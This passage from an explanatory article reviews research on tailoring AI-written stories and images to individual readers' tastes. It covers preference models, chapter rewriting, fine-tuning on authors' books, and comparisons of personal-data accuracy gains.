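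Some tastes were still visible in the choices. Chung and colleagues had a language model score the passages for 13 qualities, such as suspense, grief and vivid imagery, then estimated how much each reader favoured each quality. Most readers had only mild preferences, but one preferred dialogue far more strongly than anyone else did. Marco and colleagues took a similar approach with short stories by people and AI. They trained a separate model for each reader on measurable features of the text and grouped readers by the features that mattered to them.

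Even an accurate model of these choices might not help Ruth much. Her choices between random pairs can show that she prefers modern novels to Victorian ones, or human prose to AI prose. (In LiteraryTaste, all but six readers chose the AI passages at least as often as the human ones.) A model that used only these two preferences could predict many of her choices, but it would be no use for choosing between two AI stories about the same harbour.

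### Rewriting a story for its reader

*StoryLens* (Cui, Mei and colleagues, 2026) rewrites whole chapters of novels rather than short passages. Cui and colleagues collected reviews by 780 users of the book website Goodreads and had Gemini 3.1 Pro turn them into profiles of what each reader likes in plot, characters, language, setting and theme. Gemini also wrote five versions of each chapter, each for a different profile. They used rankings of these versions to train a reward model, then used the reward model to train a 9-billion-parameter writing model.

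In a pilot study, ten people compared original chapters with two kinds of rewrite. Adapting only the style raised average satisfaction from 3.43 to 3.51, while also adding detail, emotion and interaction between characters raised it to 4.27. If this holds more widely, changing the style is not enough to fit a story to a reader. But the pilot didn't include rewrites made for somebody else, so the richer scenes might have pleased these people whatever their tastes. The method also keeps the original plot, so Ruth would still get the reconciliation she didn't want, though it would be better written.

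The finished writing model scored 7.78 on an automatic measure of how well a chapter fitted a reader's profile, and the best general models scored 7.69. The difference is small, and a profile based on reviews leaves out any preferences the reader didn't mention.

### Fine-tuning on one author's books

A language model can learn a narrow style well if it is given enough examples. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to imitate 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. The writers received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed outline of what should happen. They had no time limit and earned $75 for each excerpt of up to 450 words.

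GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro first did the same task with the same instructions. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors. They cut the author's complete works into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one, and trained the copy to turn the description back into the author's text. They left the original passages that the human imitations were based on out of the training data.

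Readers then compared AI and human excerpts without knowing which was which. The expert judges were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and the lay judges were 516 college-educated people. They chose the better-written excerpt in some comparisons and the one closer to the author's style in others.

The study reports odds ratios, which need some care. They divide the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one:

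odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] / [(1 − p) / p] = (p / (1 − p))²

Here p is the share of choices that went to the AI. Because of the square, an odds ratio of 8.16 means that the AI won 74% of the time, not 89%. The table gives each odds ratio with the corresponding share in brackets:

| AI excerpts | Experts, style | Experts, quality | Lay readers, style | Lay readers, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a prompt | 0.16 (29%) | 0.13 (27%) | 1.06 (51%) | 1.82 (57%) |
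| After fine-tuning | 8.16 (74%) | 1.87 (58%) | 16.65 (80%) | 5.42 (70%) |

Fine-tuning reversed the experts' verdict on both questions. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports the same reversal with more extreme figures. Expert writers preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases before fine-tuning and AI writing in 62% afterwards. In interviews, some said that preferring the AI's work had made them doubt their own judgement.

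Lay readers liked the AI's prose even without fine-tuning. Similarly, Chakrabarty and colleagues report that 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages in a New York Times quiz.

The fine-tuned models had an advantage over the human imitators, because they learned from an author's complete works while the writers saw 20 excerpts. The researchers also compared only one excerpt from each model with three human ones, so the result is based on just 30 pieces of AI writing. But the result was consistent. The AI did better on style for 29 of the 30 authors and on quality for 28. Fine-tuning and generating text typically cost $81 per author, and the models did not imitate authors with more published work any better.

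This matters for personalization because it shows that fine-tuning can move a model away from its usual style. An AI-text detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and the fine-tuned models used fewer clichés. If preference training has made a model's prose too uniform for Ruth, a developer can apparently undo much of that uniformity by fine-tuning on other prose, at least in 450-word excerpts.

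Fitting a reader's taste is a different task from imitating an author's style. An author's books give the model hundreds of thousands of words that show exactly what to write, while Ruth's choices only show which of two texts she liked more. If she has a favourite living author with dry dialogue, a model tuned on that author's books might suit her well. But she may like several authors for different reasons, or love one author's sentences and dislike the endings. Lay readers in the experiment hardly agreed about quality after fine-tuning (kappa = 0.12), so even a successful imitation of an admired author divided them.

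### Personal gains in text and images

The next table shows the pairwise accuracy, in percent, of models with and without information about the person choosing. PAT is the method that gives each user 50 personal weights, and PAM∃LA is the dataset of individual ratings of recent AI images.

| Test | What people judged | Data per person | Without personal data | With personal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
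| PAT | Images for their own prompts | At least 11 pairs | 69.5 | 77.1 |
| PAM∃LA predictor, known users | Images, including older photographs and art | Often hundreds of ratings | 71.2 | 73.1 |
| LiteraryTaste, ModernBERT | 150-word passages | 90 pairs | 67.7 (majority votes) | 75.8 |
| LiteraryTaste, logistic regression | 150-word passages | 90 pairs | About 60 (estimate) | 62.4 |
| SynthesizeMe, Chatbot Arena | Chat answers | Typically 7 pairs | 71.5 | 72.2 |
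| SynthesizeMe, PRISM | Chat answers | Typically 22 pairs | 63.5 | 64.0 |

The largest gains are about eight points for both images and text, but flaws in how they were measured probably inflate them. PAT's training and test pairs may share images, and LiteraryTaste used the test pairs to choose the training epochs for its best models. The more conservative results range from half a point to about two and a half points. These results don't show that a person's taste is harder to learn from text than from images.

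The comparison can't show that taste in text is as easy to fit as taste in images, either. SynthesizeMe had far fewer choices per person than the image methods, and its choices were between chat answers, which people often pick for reasons other than taste. LiteraryTaste had more choices, but it paired passages at random, so they differed more from each other than two pictures made from the same prompt. Its passages were also too short to reveal much about taste in plots, whereas Ruth sees the whole of each picture she chooses.

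The evidence on finished output is even harder to compare. FSPO's answers beat the original model's 68% of the time and PAM∃LA's pictures beat untuned ones 57% of the time, but FSPO's participants were reading answers to everyday questions. Only PAM∃LA also compared output tuned to the user with output tuned to someone else.

The same test would work for stories. A developer could tune one model to Ruth and another to her neighbour, have both write from the same prompts, and ask Ruth which story in each pair she prefers, without telling her which model wrote it. With 300-word stories, she could read 50 pairs in about two hours.
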